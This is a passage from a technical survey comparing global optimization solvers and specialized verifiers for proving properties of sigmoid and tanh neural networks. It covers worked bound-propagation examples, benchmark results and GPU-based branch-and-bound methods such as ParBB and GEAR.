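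BARON's times with $F_3$ showed no clear trend with network size. BARON failed to finish within 28 hours on the networks with 60, 80, 240, 260 and 340 neurons but did well on the one with 700. The number of neurons cannot explain this pattern, so the particular weights must matter. Schweidtmann and Mitsos appear to have trained one network per size, so a single difficult set of weights could cause a failure. The strict tolerance may also have contributed, since a run that stopped just short of it would count as a failure, as happened with $F_4$ on the 47-neuron network.

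Schweidtmann and Mitsos note that hundreds of neurons are unreasonably many for this function and lead to overfitting. The series shows that MAiNGO can handle a wide layer when the network has two inputs. It provides no evidence about networks with many inputs, where a reduced-space search has many more variables to branch on.

### Deeper networks

In the second series, each hidden layer had 20 neurons and the number of layers rose from one to six. MAiNGO's time in reduced space grew roughly exponentially with the number of layers, although the search always had only two variables. Using envelopes was faster than using $F_3$ at every depth. In full space, neither BARON nor MAiNGO finished most of these runs.

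Depth slowed MAiNGO far more than width did. MAiNGO took longer on the six-layer network, which has 120 hidden neurons, than on a network with a single hidden layer of 700. Envelopes are looser in deeper layers, so the solver has to split the inputs into smaller boxes to compensate.

Witte and colleagues repeated the series in 2026 with MAiNGO 0.10.1 on one core of a 3.6 GHz processor. They trained ten networks for each size and solved each one five times, so their averages depend much less on a single set of weights. With six hidden layers of 20 neurons, MAiNGO took roughly 2,000 to 3,000 seconds without using subgradients to tighten intermediate intervals, and tens of seconds with the tightening. The networks with two hidden layers of 5 to 60 neurons took at most tens of seconds, even without the tightening.

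The times are not directly comparable with those of 2018 because Witte and colleagues let the inputs vary only between −2 and 2, trained on 1,000 points, and used a newer processor and a newer linear programming solver. Differences in setup may also explain why the ranking of the neuron and activation envelopes changed between the two versions of the study. They trained their networks with MATLAB for the first version and with TensorFlow for the revision, so the solver is not the only possible cause.

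A second way of linearizing the relaxations starts with one more point than there are inputs, instead of a single point at the centre of each box, and adds further points where the linear program is weakest. This did not change the ranking of the methods, but it increased the relative advantage of the neuron envelope when subgradient tightening was off.

The engineering problems in the same study show how much faster the small cases are than the large ones. Both the fermentation and the compressor problem took about 0.15 seconds or less in every configuration. Subgradient tightening did not change the number of boxes for the fermentation problem, as one would expect for a network with one hidden layer. (Witte and colleagues list two hidden layers, but the MINLPLib model has one.)

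The largest problem, an energy storage plant with 18 small networks, exceeded the two-hour limit without the tightening. With it, MAiNGO needed roughly 600 to 1,000 seconds and more than 170,000 boxes, at a looser tolerance of 0.01. Each network has a single hidden layer of five to nine neurons, so the difficulty must come from how the model combines them. A verification query on a controller that acts over several time steps could have the same structure, because it chains copies of a small network.

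### What is known about SCIP, Couenne and Gurobi

There are published bounds for SCIP on trained tanh networks, but apparently no running times. MINLPLib has included three of the 2018 problems since November 2021, each in a tanh version and an $F_3$ version. For the $F_3$ versions, it lists lower bounds from BARON, SCIP and two other global solvers, ANTIGONE and LINDO. The peaks model is MINLPLib's *ann_peaks_exp* (2021).

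| Problem | Minimum | BARON | SCIP | ANTIGONE | LINDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks | −6.56304 | −6.56370 | −6.56311 | −6.56304 | −6.56304 |
| Fermentation | about −99.937 | −99.9370 | −99.9368 | −104.8972 | −99.9366 |
| Compressors | 22,331.901 | 22,329.667 | 22,331.901 | 22,331.901 | 22,331.899 |

Using a full-space model, SCIP proved the compressor optimum to all the digits shown. BARON still had a gap of 0.6 with the same formula in 2018. A free general-purpose solver can therefore solve full-space models with exponentials of this size. SCIP's running time is not recorded.

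BARON's bounds probably understate how close it can get to the minimum. On both the peaks and the compressor problem, its bound is almost exactly 0.01% below the minimum, which suggests that BARON stopped because it had reached a relative tolerance of 0.0001. According to MINLPLib, its points and bounds cannot be used to rank solvers.

None of these comparisons includes Couenne or Gurobi, a commercial solver best known for linear and quadratic problems with integer variables. There seem to be no published running times for either on trained sigmoid or tanh networks. Anyone can download the three MINLPLib models and test current versions of all these solvers on them directly.

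The survey *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) found no published comparison between tanh networks in reduced space and ReLU networks written as mixed-integer linear programs. Because larger networks take a lot of computation to optimize globally, *Model reduction, machine learning based global optimisation* (2024) first reduces the number of variables and then either replaces the smooth activation with a piecewise-linear one or trains a ReLU network. Someone verifying a network can retrain it with ReLU only if it is not yet in use.

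## How specialized neural network verifiers compare

Specialized verifiers can prove properties of sigmoid and tanh networks with hundreds or thousands of inputs, while the solver studies typically use networks with two to five. However, the verifiers check only whether the margin stays positive, usually on a very small box around one input, and they often stop without an answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in this annual competition combine branch-and-bound with linear bound propagation on a GPU.

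### Linear bound propagation on three tanh neurons

Linear bound propagation replaces each activation with straight lines and substitutes backwards from the margin to the inputs. The earlier three-neuron network is large enough to follow every step:

$$z = \tanh(x), \qquad h = 0.6 + \tanh(3z) - \tanh(z), \qquad -2 \le x \le 2.$$

Its true minimum is 0.146, so the property holds.

1. Find an interval for each pre-activation. Since $z$ lies between −0.964 and 0.964, $3z$ lies between −2.892 and 2.892.
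2. Bound the last activations by lines. The margin contains $\tanh(3z)$ with a plus sign, so a lower bound on $h$ needs a line below it. It contains $\tanh(z)$ with a minus sign, so that neuron needs a line above it. The straight parts of the two envelopes give
$$\tanh(3z) \ge 0.4512 \cdot 3z - 0.311, \qquad \tanh(z) \le 0.826\,z + 0.050.$$
3. Substitute both lines and collect terms: $h \ge 0.239 + 0.528\,z$.
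4. Go back one layer. The coefficient of $z$ is positive, so $z$ needs a lower line too. On the interval from −2 to 2 this is $z \ge 0.5816\,x - 0.199$, and substituting it gives $h \ge 0.134 + 0.307\,x$.
5. Minimize over the box. The slope is positive, so the minimum is at $x = -2$, and $h \ge -0.480$.

In a larger network each step handles a whole layer. Suppose the bound so far is $h \ge \sum_i \gamma_i z_i + c$, and the lines for neuron $i$ are $\underline s_i a_i + \underline r_i \le z_i \le \overline s_i a_i + \overline r_i$. Then

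$$h \;\ge\; c + \sum_{\gamma_i>0} \gamma_i\,(\underline s_i a_i + \underline r_i) + \sum_{\gamma_i<0} \gamma_i\,(\overline s_i a_i + \overline r_i).$$

Replacing each $a_i$ with its weighted sum gives the coefficients for the previous layer. The same procedure, applied to each pre-activation instead of the margin, gives the pre-activation intervals.

McCormick's rule lets $z$ take a different value on each path to the margin. Collecting terms in step 3 avoids this because the verifier adds the two coefficients, $1.354 - 0.826 = 0.528$, before choosing a line for $z$.

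The result of −0.480 is still poor, because the lines in step 2 are not the best ones. Any tangent to $\tanh(a)$ at a point between −2.892 and −0.952 is also a valid lower line for the first of the two neurons. The tangent at −1.261 has the slope 0.2753, which turns the bound in step 3 into

$$h \ge 0.6 - 0.504 - 0.050 + (3 \cdot 0.2753 - 0.826)\,z = 0.046.$$

The coefficient of $z$ vanishes, and the property is proved.

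| Method, on the whole box | Lower bound on $h$ |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1.140 |
| Linear bound propagation, first choice of lines | −0.480 |
| McCormick relaxation in reduced space | −0.283 |
| Linear bound propagation, best lines | 0.046 |
| Full-space relaxation with envelopes | 0.046 |

α,β-CROWN searches for good tangent lines by gradient ascent on the bound. The α in its name refers to this step. Every tangent it tries is valid, so if the search stops early, the bound may be weaker but is still correct, apart from rounding errors.

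### Splitting neurons on a GPU

If even the best lines give a negative bound, the verifier has to split the problem into smaller cases. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that does this for activations other than ReLU. GenBaB splits the pre-activation interval of one neuron at a time and bounds the margin on each part with new lines.

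If the bias in the example is lowered from 0.6 to 0.5, the property still holds, but the best bound drops to −0.054, so a proof requires a split. Most of the remaining error comes from the line above $\tanh(z)$. Splitting that neuron's interval at zero gives bounds of −0.026 on the left part and 0.189 on the right. Splitting the left part again at its midpoint, −0.482, gives bounds of 0.053 and 0.038. All three parts now have positive bounds, which proves the property.

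On the right part, where $z \ge 0$, the lines give $h \ge 0.189 + 0.354\,z$. Over the old range of $z$, this bound falls to −0.152, at a value of $z$ that the split has excluded. To use the split and obtain 0.189, the verifier subtracts $\beta z$ from the bound, with $\beta \ge 0$. This cannot raise the bound where $z \ge 0$, so it remains valid there. With $\beta = 0.354$, the term in $z$ disappears and 0.189 remains. α,β-CROWN optimizes one such multiplier for each split, which explains the β in its name.

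Unlike a ReLU neuron, which becomes linear after one split at zero, a tanh neuron stays nonlinear after any split, so GenBaB may have to split it several times, and the position of each split matters. Before verification, GenBaB computes a table of split points that minimize the area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two parts. Computing this table took 49 seconds for sigmoid and 55 for tanh, and is done once per network. GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating the new bound for each candidate from linear bounds it has already stored.

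A GPU suits this arithmetic because each propagation step multiplies matrices, and a GPU can do that for many subproblems at once. GenBaB keeps the list of open subproblems in main memory, loads as many as fit onto the GPU, bounds them together and returns the unproved ones to the list. After splitting one neuron's interval, it leaves the intervals of all other neurons unchanged. A general solver would tighten them, but skipping that step keeps the memory needed for each subproblem close to that of running the network once.

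### Results on sigmoid and tanh networks

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on image classifiers with a limit of 300 seconds per query. For each query, GenBaB had to determine whether the predicted class stays the same when every pixel may change by up to a given amount. All runs used one NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017.

The MNIST handwritten-digit networks came from earlier papers, and their queries cover the first 100 test images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Shi and colleagues trained their own networks and kept only hard queries. They removed every image that plain linear bound propagation could verify or for which an attack found a counterexample. An attack here is a local search for a misclassified input inside the box. In the table, "6×200" means six layers of 200 neurons, and the last column gives the number of queries that attacks did not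 refute.

| Network | Largest pixel change | Verified without branching | Verified with branching | Not refuted by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sigmoid 6×100 | 0.015 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| MNIST, sigmoid 6×200 | 0.012 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| MNIST, sigmoid 9×100 | 0.015 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| MNIST, sigmoid, small convolutional | 0.014 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| MNIST, tanh 6×100 | 0.006 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| MNIST, tanh 6×200 | 0.002 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
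| MNIST, tanh 9×100 | 0.006 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| MNIST, tanh, small convolutional | 0.005 | 69 | 75 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid 4×100 | 1/255 | 28 | 58 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid 4×500 | 1/255 | 16 | 24 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid 6×100 | 1/255 | 43 | 64 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid 6×200 | 1/255 | 39 | 50 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, tanh 4×100 | 1/255 | 25 | 49 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, tanh 6×100 | 1/255 | 6 | 10 | 100 |

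On the MNIST networks, optimizing the bounding lines helped far more than branching. Propagation with fixed lines verified 371 of the 800 queries, optimizing the lines raised this to 553, and adding branching raised it to 585. Attacks refuted another 34, leaving 181 undecided. Branching added nothing on the sigmoid 9×100 and tanh 6×100 networks. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on the remaining images were too loose for branching to help, possibly because these networks were not trained for robustness.

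Branching mattered more on CIFAR-10, where it raised the number of verified queries from 157 to 255 out of 600, partly because the selection excluded queries that need no branching. Shi and colleagues also trained these networks on attacked images, because the outputs of ordinary networks change so easily that verification succeeds only for much smaller pixel changes. Even so, more than half of the queries remained undecided after five minutes, including 90 of the 100 on the tanh 6×100 network.

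The power-flow benchmark is closer to an engineering problem. A ReLU network outputs operating settings for power plants, and then operations such as sigmoids, sines and products compute how badly those settings violate the physical constraints. GenBaB verified 22 of the 23 queries, and an attack found a counterexample to the other. Without branching, α,β-CROWN verified 16. Branching only on the ReLU neurons verified 18 or 21, depending on the rule for choosing them, so branching on the smooth operations as well verified at least one more query.

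### More proofs than there were true properties

The MNIST comparison includes a result from a 2022 paper on the verifier Marabou, which reported 96 of 100 images verified for the sigmoid 9×100 network. Attacks had found counterexamples for eight of the 100 images, so at most 92 could be verified correctly. If both experiments used the same network, images and pixel changes, Marabou wrongly verified at least four images. Shi and colleagues marked the result as not fully valid and left it out of their claims.

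The error was noticed only because the total exceeded 92. Marabou's 65 on the sigmoid 6×100 network is below the limit of 93, but those 65 could still include some of the seven images that attacks had refuted. Comparing verdicts image by image would reveal this, and it requires no new computation when both sets of results are available. The comparison can only disprove claimed proofs, because a failed attack does not confirm a proof.

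The choice of queries can remove this check. GenBaB's CIFAR-10 tests contain no image with a known counterexample, so a false proof there would go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues give a similar warning about the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, whose designers filtered out most queries with counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries in that benchmark, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, proved 123. The benchmark provides no way to check whether the other 77 proofs are correct.

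The competition therefore includes a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. In 2026, the verifier NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the benchmark's 60 queries, and α,β-CROWN received one. The benchmark's networks use ReLU, so the results provide little evidence of whether the verifiers' sigmoid and tanh relaxations contain errors.

The scoring also discourages false claims. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Since 2026 a counterexample has had to satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organizers recompute the network's output. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets the points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools that claim a proof.

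### Newest competition results

Four benchmarks in the 2026 competition combine sigmoids with ReLU, and none consists purely of sigmoid or tanh networks. Of the 69 queries in an enlarged power-flow benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 62 and refuted 6. It solved all 72 queries about distorted digits, all 194 about networks that predict quantities inside computer systems, and 66 of 72 about an object detector. Ladner and colleagues also list a deliberately simple baseline that uses attacks and optimized lines but no branching. It solved 17, 61, 26 and 8 queries on these benchmarks, in the same order, so only the distorted-digit benchmark consisted mostly of easy queries. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344 points. Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,279.

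### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

MAiNGO splits only the ranges of the inputs, while GenBaB splits the ranges of neurons. Which works better depends mainly on the number of inputs. Halving each input's range once produces 4 boxes for two inputs, 32 for five, and about $10^{236}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

A search does not have to split every input, but when there are many inputs, splitting one does little to narrow a neuron's pre-activation interval. If all inputs contribute equally to the interval's width, halving the range of one input narrows the interval by 25% when there are two inputs, but by only 0.06% when there are 784. Splitting the neuron itself halves its interval regardless of the number of inputs.

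With two to five inputs, splitting inputs has the advantage, because it narrows intervals in every layer, while GenBaB's neuron split changes only one interval. Some verifiers therefore split either inputs or neurons, depending on the problem. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT, which came third in 2026, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on large ReLU networks.

Neuron splitting can also make the number of subproblems grow exponentially. Splitting 30 neurons once each can produce a billion subproblems. Splitting succeeds when the first bound is close to zero and a few neurons cause most of the error. The 90 undecided tanh queries on CIFAR-10 probably did not meet these conditions.

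BARON and SCIP can also split neurons if the model uses a full-space formulation. They differ from GenBaB mainly in the work they do on each subproblem.

### A linear program at every node

A linear program can keep several lines for each neuron and find the combination that gives the best bound, whereas propagation uses one line per neuron at a time. In the three-neuron example with bias 0.6, the first choice of lines gave a bound of −0.480. Adding the tangent to $\tanh(a)$ at $a = -2.892$ to a linear program raises the bound to −0.021. Neither line below $\tanh(3z)$ gives this bound alone, because the steep one is loose for small $z$ and the flat one is loose for large $z$, but a solution of the linear program must satisfy both at the same $z$.

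Optimizing the lines recovers this advantage. In the example, it gives a tighter bound than the linear program because gradient ascent can use a tangent that the program does not contain. The program would match the result if the solver added that tangent. A linear program can still be tighter when it includes cutting planes that involve several neurons at once, or when the solver has first used it to shrink the intervals. Ladner and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN itself can add cutting planes to the propagation, and that on some smaller networks it passes its pre-activation intervals to a mixed-integer solver.

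The disadvantage of the global solvers is the time they take per node. For a network with 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 200 neurons and 10 outputs, the full-space model has 3,194 variables and 2,410 equations before the solver adds any variables for exponentials. The first layer contributes 156,800 coefficients. Propagating one bound back through this network takes about 360,000 multiplications, one for each weight, and a GPU can do this for many subproblems at the same time. A linear programming solver takes steps that depend on earlier ones, and branch-and-bound solvers usually solve their linear programs one after another. Zhou and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in general optimization, between computing a tighter bound on each box and processing many more boxes per second.

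Like GenBaB, VeriNet branches on sigmoid and tanh networks, but it depends on a commercial linear programming solver. Comparing the two therefore comes closest to testing the effect of using linear programs on smooth networks. On the three fully connected sigmoid networks for MNIST, VeriNet verified 65, 81 and 56 images, while GenBaB verified 71, 83 and 62. On the tanh networks, VeriNet verified 31, 30 and 16, while GenBaB verified 65, 78 and 59. The verifiers also differ in their relaxations and splitting rules, so the linear programs may account for only part of the gap. The small difference on the sigmoid networks suggests that linear programs can still be competitive at this size.

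### Scale and strength of the answer

| | MAiNGO, reduced space | BARON, SCIP and EAGO | GenBaB, MNIST | GenBaB, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Trained, tanh | Random, sigmoid | Trained, sigmoid and tanh | Trained, sigmoid and tanh |
| Inputs | 1 to 3 | 2 to 5 | 784 | 3,072 |
| Hidden neurons | Up to 700 | Up to 20 | About 600 to 1,200 | About 400 to 2,000 |
| Hidden layers | 1 to 6 | 1 to 4 | 6 to 9 | 4 to 6 |
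| Time limit | 100,000 s | 900 s | 300 s | 300 s |
| Answer | Minimum to within 0.0001 | Minimum within a tolerance | Proved or undecided | Proved or undecided |

The table covers the 2018 and 2022 solver studies and the fully connected networks from the GenBaB tests. It leaves out the cumene plant problem, which no solver finished.

The verifier's task is easier than its numbers of inputs and neurons suggest, because each input varies over a much smaller range than in the peaks problem. There, both inputs run from −3 to 3, so a neuron with two weights of size 1 has a pre-activation interval 12 units wide, which covers almost all of tanh's S-shape. A CIFAR-10 pixel may change by only 1/255 in either direction. If a first-layer neuron has 3,072 weights with an average size of 0.02, its interval is 0.48 wide. Tanh is close to a straight line over such a short interval, so two lines can enclose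 it tightly. The intervals widen in later layers, but they start out much narrower.

A global solver that finishes also gives a stronger answer than a verifier. It returns the minimum, its location and a proved bound on the error, so one run settles the query for every threshold outside the tolerance and shows the engineer how much margin is left. A verifier's proof settles only one threshold. To find the minimum value, the user would have to repeat the query with different thresholds, and the search would stall at the first one the verifier could not decide.

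Neither global solvers nor specialized verifiers normally account for rounding errors. α,β-CROWN can run in single or double precision, and single precision makes errors more likely when the margin is close to zero. PyRAT is an exception among the leading verifiers. Its developers state that its bounds remain sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU instead of a GPU. It supports sigmoid networks, so it could serve as a second check on a proof from MAiNGO or BARON.

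### No direct test on the same network

No published test seems to compare BARON, SCIP, Couenne or MAiNGO with a neural network verifier on the same sigmoid or tanh network. Researchers testing the solvers and those testing the verifiers have used different networks, boxes, time limits and hardware. Zhou and colleagues compared BARON, SCIP and Couenne with a program that uses linear bound propagation, but they did so on general optimization problems, and their main results do not report any smooth network separately.

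In this indirect comparison, verifiers have proved hundreds of properties of smooth networks with 784 or more inputs, and the solver studies contain no comparable result. MAiNGO has found global minima of networks with up to three inputs over their whole operating range and proved that they are global, often in under a second. The verifier studies do not report minima.

This comparison does not show which program is faster on a network that both could handle. α,β-CROWN might prove within seconds that the output of the peaks network stays above −6.57, or the wide input box might keep its linear bounds too loose through many rounds of splitting. Engineering networks can also have much larger weights than the image classifiers. One neuron in the fermentation network has a pre-activation that ranges from −93 to 296, while GenBaB's table of split points covers only intervals between −5 and 5.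 Nobody seems to have reported how BARON or SCIP performs on an MNIST query with a box as small as those in the verifier tests. Given good pre-activation intervals, they might prove the easy queries at the first node.

The three network models in MINLPLib would suit a direct test. Someone would have to export the peaks network to ONNX, the exchange format that verifiers read, and run all the programs on the same input box with the same thresholds. Thresholds close to the minimum of −6.563 would be the most informative, since a loose bound is enough to prove thresholds far below it. The test should also include some just above the minimum, to catch false proofs.

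## Global solvers that bound many boxes at once on a GPU

Specialized verifiers get much of their speed from bounding thousands of subproblems together on a GPU, and a few global solvers now do the same with boxes. They use looser bounds on each box so that they can process far more boxes per second. In the largest test so far, GEAR, a solver built by Zhou and colleagues, solved 421 of 505 general optimization problems within three minutes each, more than Gurobi, SCIP or BARON. The evidence on neural networks is much more limited. On one small trained network, an earlier GPU solver took 4.3 seconds, while BARON with its normal preprocessing took 0.13 seconds.

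Alston (2026) lists MAiNGO (since 2025) and EAGO (since 2022) as global solvers that use a GPU. BARON, ANTIGONE and SCIP do not use one.

A GPU is fast when it applies the same instructions to many numbers at once, and the relaxation of a single box is too small to keep it busy. Gottlieb and Stuber (2025) note in *GPU-Parallel Branch-and-Bound with Custom Kernels and Specialized PDLP* that the local solver MadNLP benefits from a GPU on problems with more than 20,000 variables, but typical global optimization problems are several orders of magnitude smaller. However, the boxes in a search share the same formulas and differ only in their limits, so a GPU can bound thousands of them in one step.

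### Interval arithmetic on many small pieces

The simplest bounds to compute this way come from interval arithmetic. In *Accelerating deterministic global optimization via GPU-parallel interval arithmetic* (2025), Zhang, Kerkenhoff and colleagues divide the search region into many subdomains and bound each on the GPU. The coauthors include Bongartz and Mitsos, two of MAiNGO's developers.

The earlier example $f(x) = \tanh(x) - 0.5\tanh(2x)$ on $-1 \le x \le 2$ shows how much dividing the box helps. Interval arithmetic on the whole box gives a lower bound of −1.261, while the true minimum is −0.2796. Cutting the box into equal pieces and taking the smallest of their bounds gives −0.626 with four pieces, −0.2989 with 16 and −0.2876 with 32. The bound from 16 pieces is about as tight as the −0.2987 that the tanh envelopes gave on the whole box. With 32 pieces the solver proves $f > -0.29$ in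 a single batch, whereas bisection with interval arithmetic took eight splits, one after another.

The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range into 32 parts produces 1,024 pieces for two inputs and 33.6 million for five. Most networks with more than a few inputs need a tighter bound on each piece.

### McCormick relaxations on a GPU

Gottlieb, Xu and Stuber (2024) moved McCormick relaxations to the GPU in *Automatic source code generation for deterministic global optimization with parallel architectures*. The usual libraries, such as MAiNGO's MC++, apply McCormick's rules one operation at a time while the program runs, choosing the rule that fits the current interval. Gottlieb and colleagues instead generate code for the whole formula in advance, including all the possible rules, and the GPU runs it for many points and boxes at once.

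For the exponential of a sum of two variables, computing one million relaxation values took 80 milliseconds with EAGO's ordinary library, 6.8 with the generated code on the same processor core and 0.08 on the GPU. Part of the gain therefore comes from the code, not the hardware. The ordinary library also does more work, since it computes subgradients, intervals and the concave relaxation at the same time.

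To get a lower bound for a box without solving a linear program, the method samples the convex relaxation at $2n+1$ points, where $n$ is the number of variables. Let $y_0$ be its value at the centre and $y_{\pm i}$ its values a fraction $\alpha_i$ of the way from the centre to the two faces in direction $i$. Then

$$L = y_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\max(y_{+i},\, y_{-i}) - y_0}{\alpha_i}$$

is a valid lower bound. Gottlieb and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.00002. With such a small step and a smooth relaxation, the formula gives almost the same bound as a single tangent plane at the centre, which is what MAiNGO used in 2018. For the function $f$ above, that bound is −0.53. A larger step can only weaken it, because the relaxation is convex. With $\alpha = 1$ it falls to −1.04.

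The ParBB solver starts with one local search, divides the region into 8,192 boxes and then bounds up to 8,192 boxes per iteration. It uses the network's value at the centre of each box as an upper bound.

ParBB has no bound tightening, so Gottlieb and colleagues switched off preprocessing and bound tightening in the other solvers for the main comparison. They ran those solvers on one thread of a Xeon processor and ParBB on an NVIDIA Quadro GV100. For the closest comparison, they gave EAGO the same sampling bound on the CPU.

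| | Neural network | Vapour pressure | Reaction kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| ParBB, GPU | 4.3 s | unfinished | 95% in 0.88 s |
| EAGO with the same bound, CPU | 95 s | unfinished | 95% in 79 s |
| EAGO with linear programs, CPU | 64 s | 74 s | 95% in 21 s |
| SCIP, reduced | 22 s | 360 s | below 95% |
| BARON, reduced | no progress | little progress | not run |
| BARON with preprocessing | 0.13 s | 3.3 s | not run |

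The time limit was two hours. No solver finished the kinetics problem, so the table shows how long each took to reach 95% convergence.

The network, which has eight inputs and three hidden neurons, is the algae bioreactor model that Smith and colleagues optimized with BARON in 2013. ParBB was 22 times as fast on it as EAGO with the same bound, examining about 150,000 boxes per second compared with about 8,400 for EAGO. But BARON with its normal settings was 33 times as fast as ParBB and solved the problem during preprocessing or at the first node. For a network this small, searching many boxes at once for a few seconds does not make up for missing bound tightening.

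On the vapour pressure problem, which fits six parameters to 50 measurements, ParBB's looser bound kept it from converging within two hours. It reached 97.2% convergence after examining 200 million boxes, almost 4,000 times the 51,000 that EAGO with linear programs needed to solve the problem. Too many small boxes around the minimum had bounds just below the best known value. However, ParBB took only 86 seconds to get as far as EAGO with the sampling bound did in two hours, a speed-up of 84.

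ParBB did best on the kinetics problem, partly because each evaluation follows a chemical reaction through 200 time steps. With the sampling bound, ParBB took 61 seconds to match the result EAGO reached in two hours, which is 118 times as fast. A controller network that acts over many time steps repeats calculations in a similar chain, so it might also suit this approach.

In the published version of the software, the code generator supports arithmetic, squares and exponentials but not tanh, so it cannot use the tanh envelopes. A generated function accepts at most eight variables unless the user splits the formula by hand, and the bioreactor network has exactly eight inputs. Gottlieb and colleagues also recommend double precision because a relaxation involves many operations. Most GPUs are much slower in double precision than in single precision, though the GV100 is an exception.

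### Linear programs in batches

A GPU solver can tighten the bounds by computing subgradients and solving a small linear program for every box. Gottlieb and Stuber developed both steps. Their subgradient code was roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as the CPU library in preliminary tests. For the linear programs, they adapted PDLP, which is easy to run in parallel because it needs only simple matrix operations.

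They measured the average time over 20,480 linear programs from MINLPLib problems and compared it with the open-source solver GLPK on a CPU. With 2 variables and no constraints, the GPU took 0.66 microseconds per program and GLPK took 78, a speed-up of about 119. With 90 variables and 78 constraints, the GPU took 749 microseconds and GLPK took 1,145, a speed-up of only about 1.5.

This difference favours the reduced-space formulation of a network. A network with 2 inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons has 2 variables and no constraints in reduced space, like one of the two smallest programs in the test. In full space it has 83 variables and 81 equations, about the size of the largest program. The GPU would probably lose most of its advantage on the full-space model.

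*GPU Enhanced Deterministic Global Optimization* (2025) describes a search in which the GPU computes only the lower bounds, the step that takes most of the time in an ordinary search. The CPU still chooses, tightens and splits the boxes, and looks for upper bounds.

### GEAR and the problem of constraints

GEAR replaces McCormick relaxations with the linear bound propagation of neural network verifiers. On each box $B$, it computes one linear function below the objective $f_0$ and one below each constraint function $f_i$, where a point is feasible if every $f_i(x) \le 0$:

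$$a_i^\top x + c_i \le f_i(x), \qquad i = 0, \dots, m.$$

The coefficients for thousands of boxes fit into a few large arrays, so the GPU can process all the boxes together.

A verifier can minimize the first of these functions over the box, but this is not enough when the problem has constraints. The paper gives the example of minimizing $x$ for $0 \le x \le 1$, subject to $x \ge 1/2$. The answer is 1/2, but a bound from the objective alone is 0 on every box that contains 0. Splitting the box does not raise this lower bound, because one of the resulting boxes always contains 0.

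GEAR's remedy is the bound with nonnegative multipliers that could also serve to check a solver's proof. It adds each constraint to the objective with a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$. At feasible points the added terms are zero or negative, so the result is still a lower bound. In the example, the constraint is $1/2 - x \le 0$, and the sum is

$$x + \lambda\left(\tfrac12 - x\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the minimum of the sum on the box is 0. With $\lambda = 0.8$, it is 0.4, and with $\lambda = 1$ the sum equals 1/2 everywhere, which is the exact answer. GEAR improves the weights with a fixed number of gradient steps and keeps the best bound.

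The best weights give the same bound as a linear program built from the same linear functions. A conventional solver's linear program can still be tighter, because GEAR keeps only one linear function per constraint. For products, GEAR chooses the plane that gives the best bound on the current box. In one of the paper's examples, the two lower planes to choose from have minima of −10 and 2 on the same box.

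### Discarding and clipping boxes

The same linear functions can show that a box contains no feasible point. On the box from 0 to 0.4, for example, $1/2 - x$ is at least 0.1, so the constraint fails everywhere and GEAR discards the box. Sometimes only a combination of constraints rules out a box. The constraints $x \ge 0.6$ and $x \le 0.4$ can each hold somewhere between 0 and 1, but adding $0.6 - x \le 0$ and $x - 0.4 \le 0$ gives $0.2 \le 0$, which is impossible. GEAR tests constraints individually on every box. For the boxes with the lowest bounds, it also solves a linear program on the CPU to find such combinations.

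If GEAR cannot rule out a box, it can clip off the part that violates a constraint. In the paper's example, this shrinks the box from $[0, 1]$ to $[1/2, 1]$. GEAR also uses the constraints to narrow the intervals of intermediate expressions, which tightens the lines in the next propagation.

Clipping can help with a network too, if the query has $h \le 0$ as a constraint. Take the three-neuron network from the previous section, with $h = 0.6 + \tanh(3z) - \tanh(z)$, $z = \tanh(x)$ and $-2 \le x \le 2$. The first choice of lines gave

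$$h \ge 0.134 + 0.307\,x,$$

and its minimum of −0.480 proved nothing. But a counterexample needs $h \le 0$, so it can only lie where $x \le -0.436$. On the remaining box from −2 to −0.436, every pre-activation is negative and each activation is convex. A chord above and a parallel tangent below each curve now give a lower bound of about 0.09, which proves the property. One clipping step replaces both the search for better lines and the splitting.

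### Feasible points and the choice of a split

To find the feasible points that an optimizer needs, GEAR uses an augmented Lagrangian method, which penalizes violations and adjusts the penalty after each round. With multipliers $\mu_i \ge 0$ and a penalty factor $\rho > 0$, each round approximately minimizes

$$f_0(x) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{i=1}^m \max\left\{0,\; f_i(x) + \frac{\mu_i}{\rho}\right\}^2$$

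over the box and then replaces $\mu_i$ by $\max\{0, \mu_i + \rho f_i(x)\}$. If the largest violation does not fall enough, $\rho$ increases.

In the example with $x \ge 1/2$, let $\rho = 10$ and $\mu = 0$. The first round ends at $x = 0.4$, which violates the constraint by 0.1, so $\mu$ rises to 1. The second round ends at $x = 1/2$, the correct answer. GEAR can shorten this process by starting from the rescaled multipliers of its lower bound. Here the best multiplier was $\lambda = 1$, and starting with $\mu = 1$ gives $x = 1/2$ in the first round. GEAR accepts a point only after checking it against the original constraints.

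To choose which variable to split, GEAR computes a score for each variable $j$ from its width $w_j$ on the current box:

$$S_j = w_j\left(|a_{0j}| + \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i |a_{ij}|\right).$$

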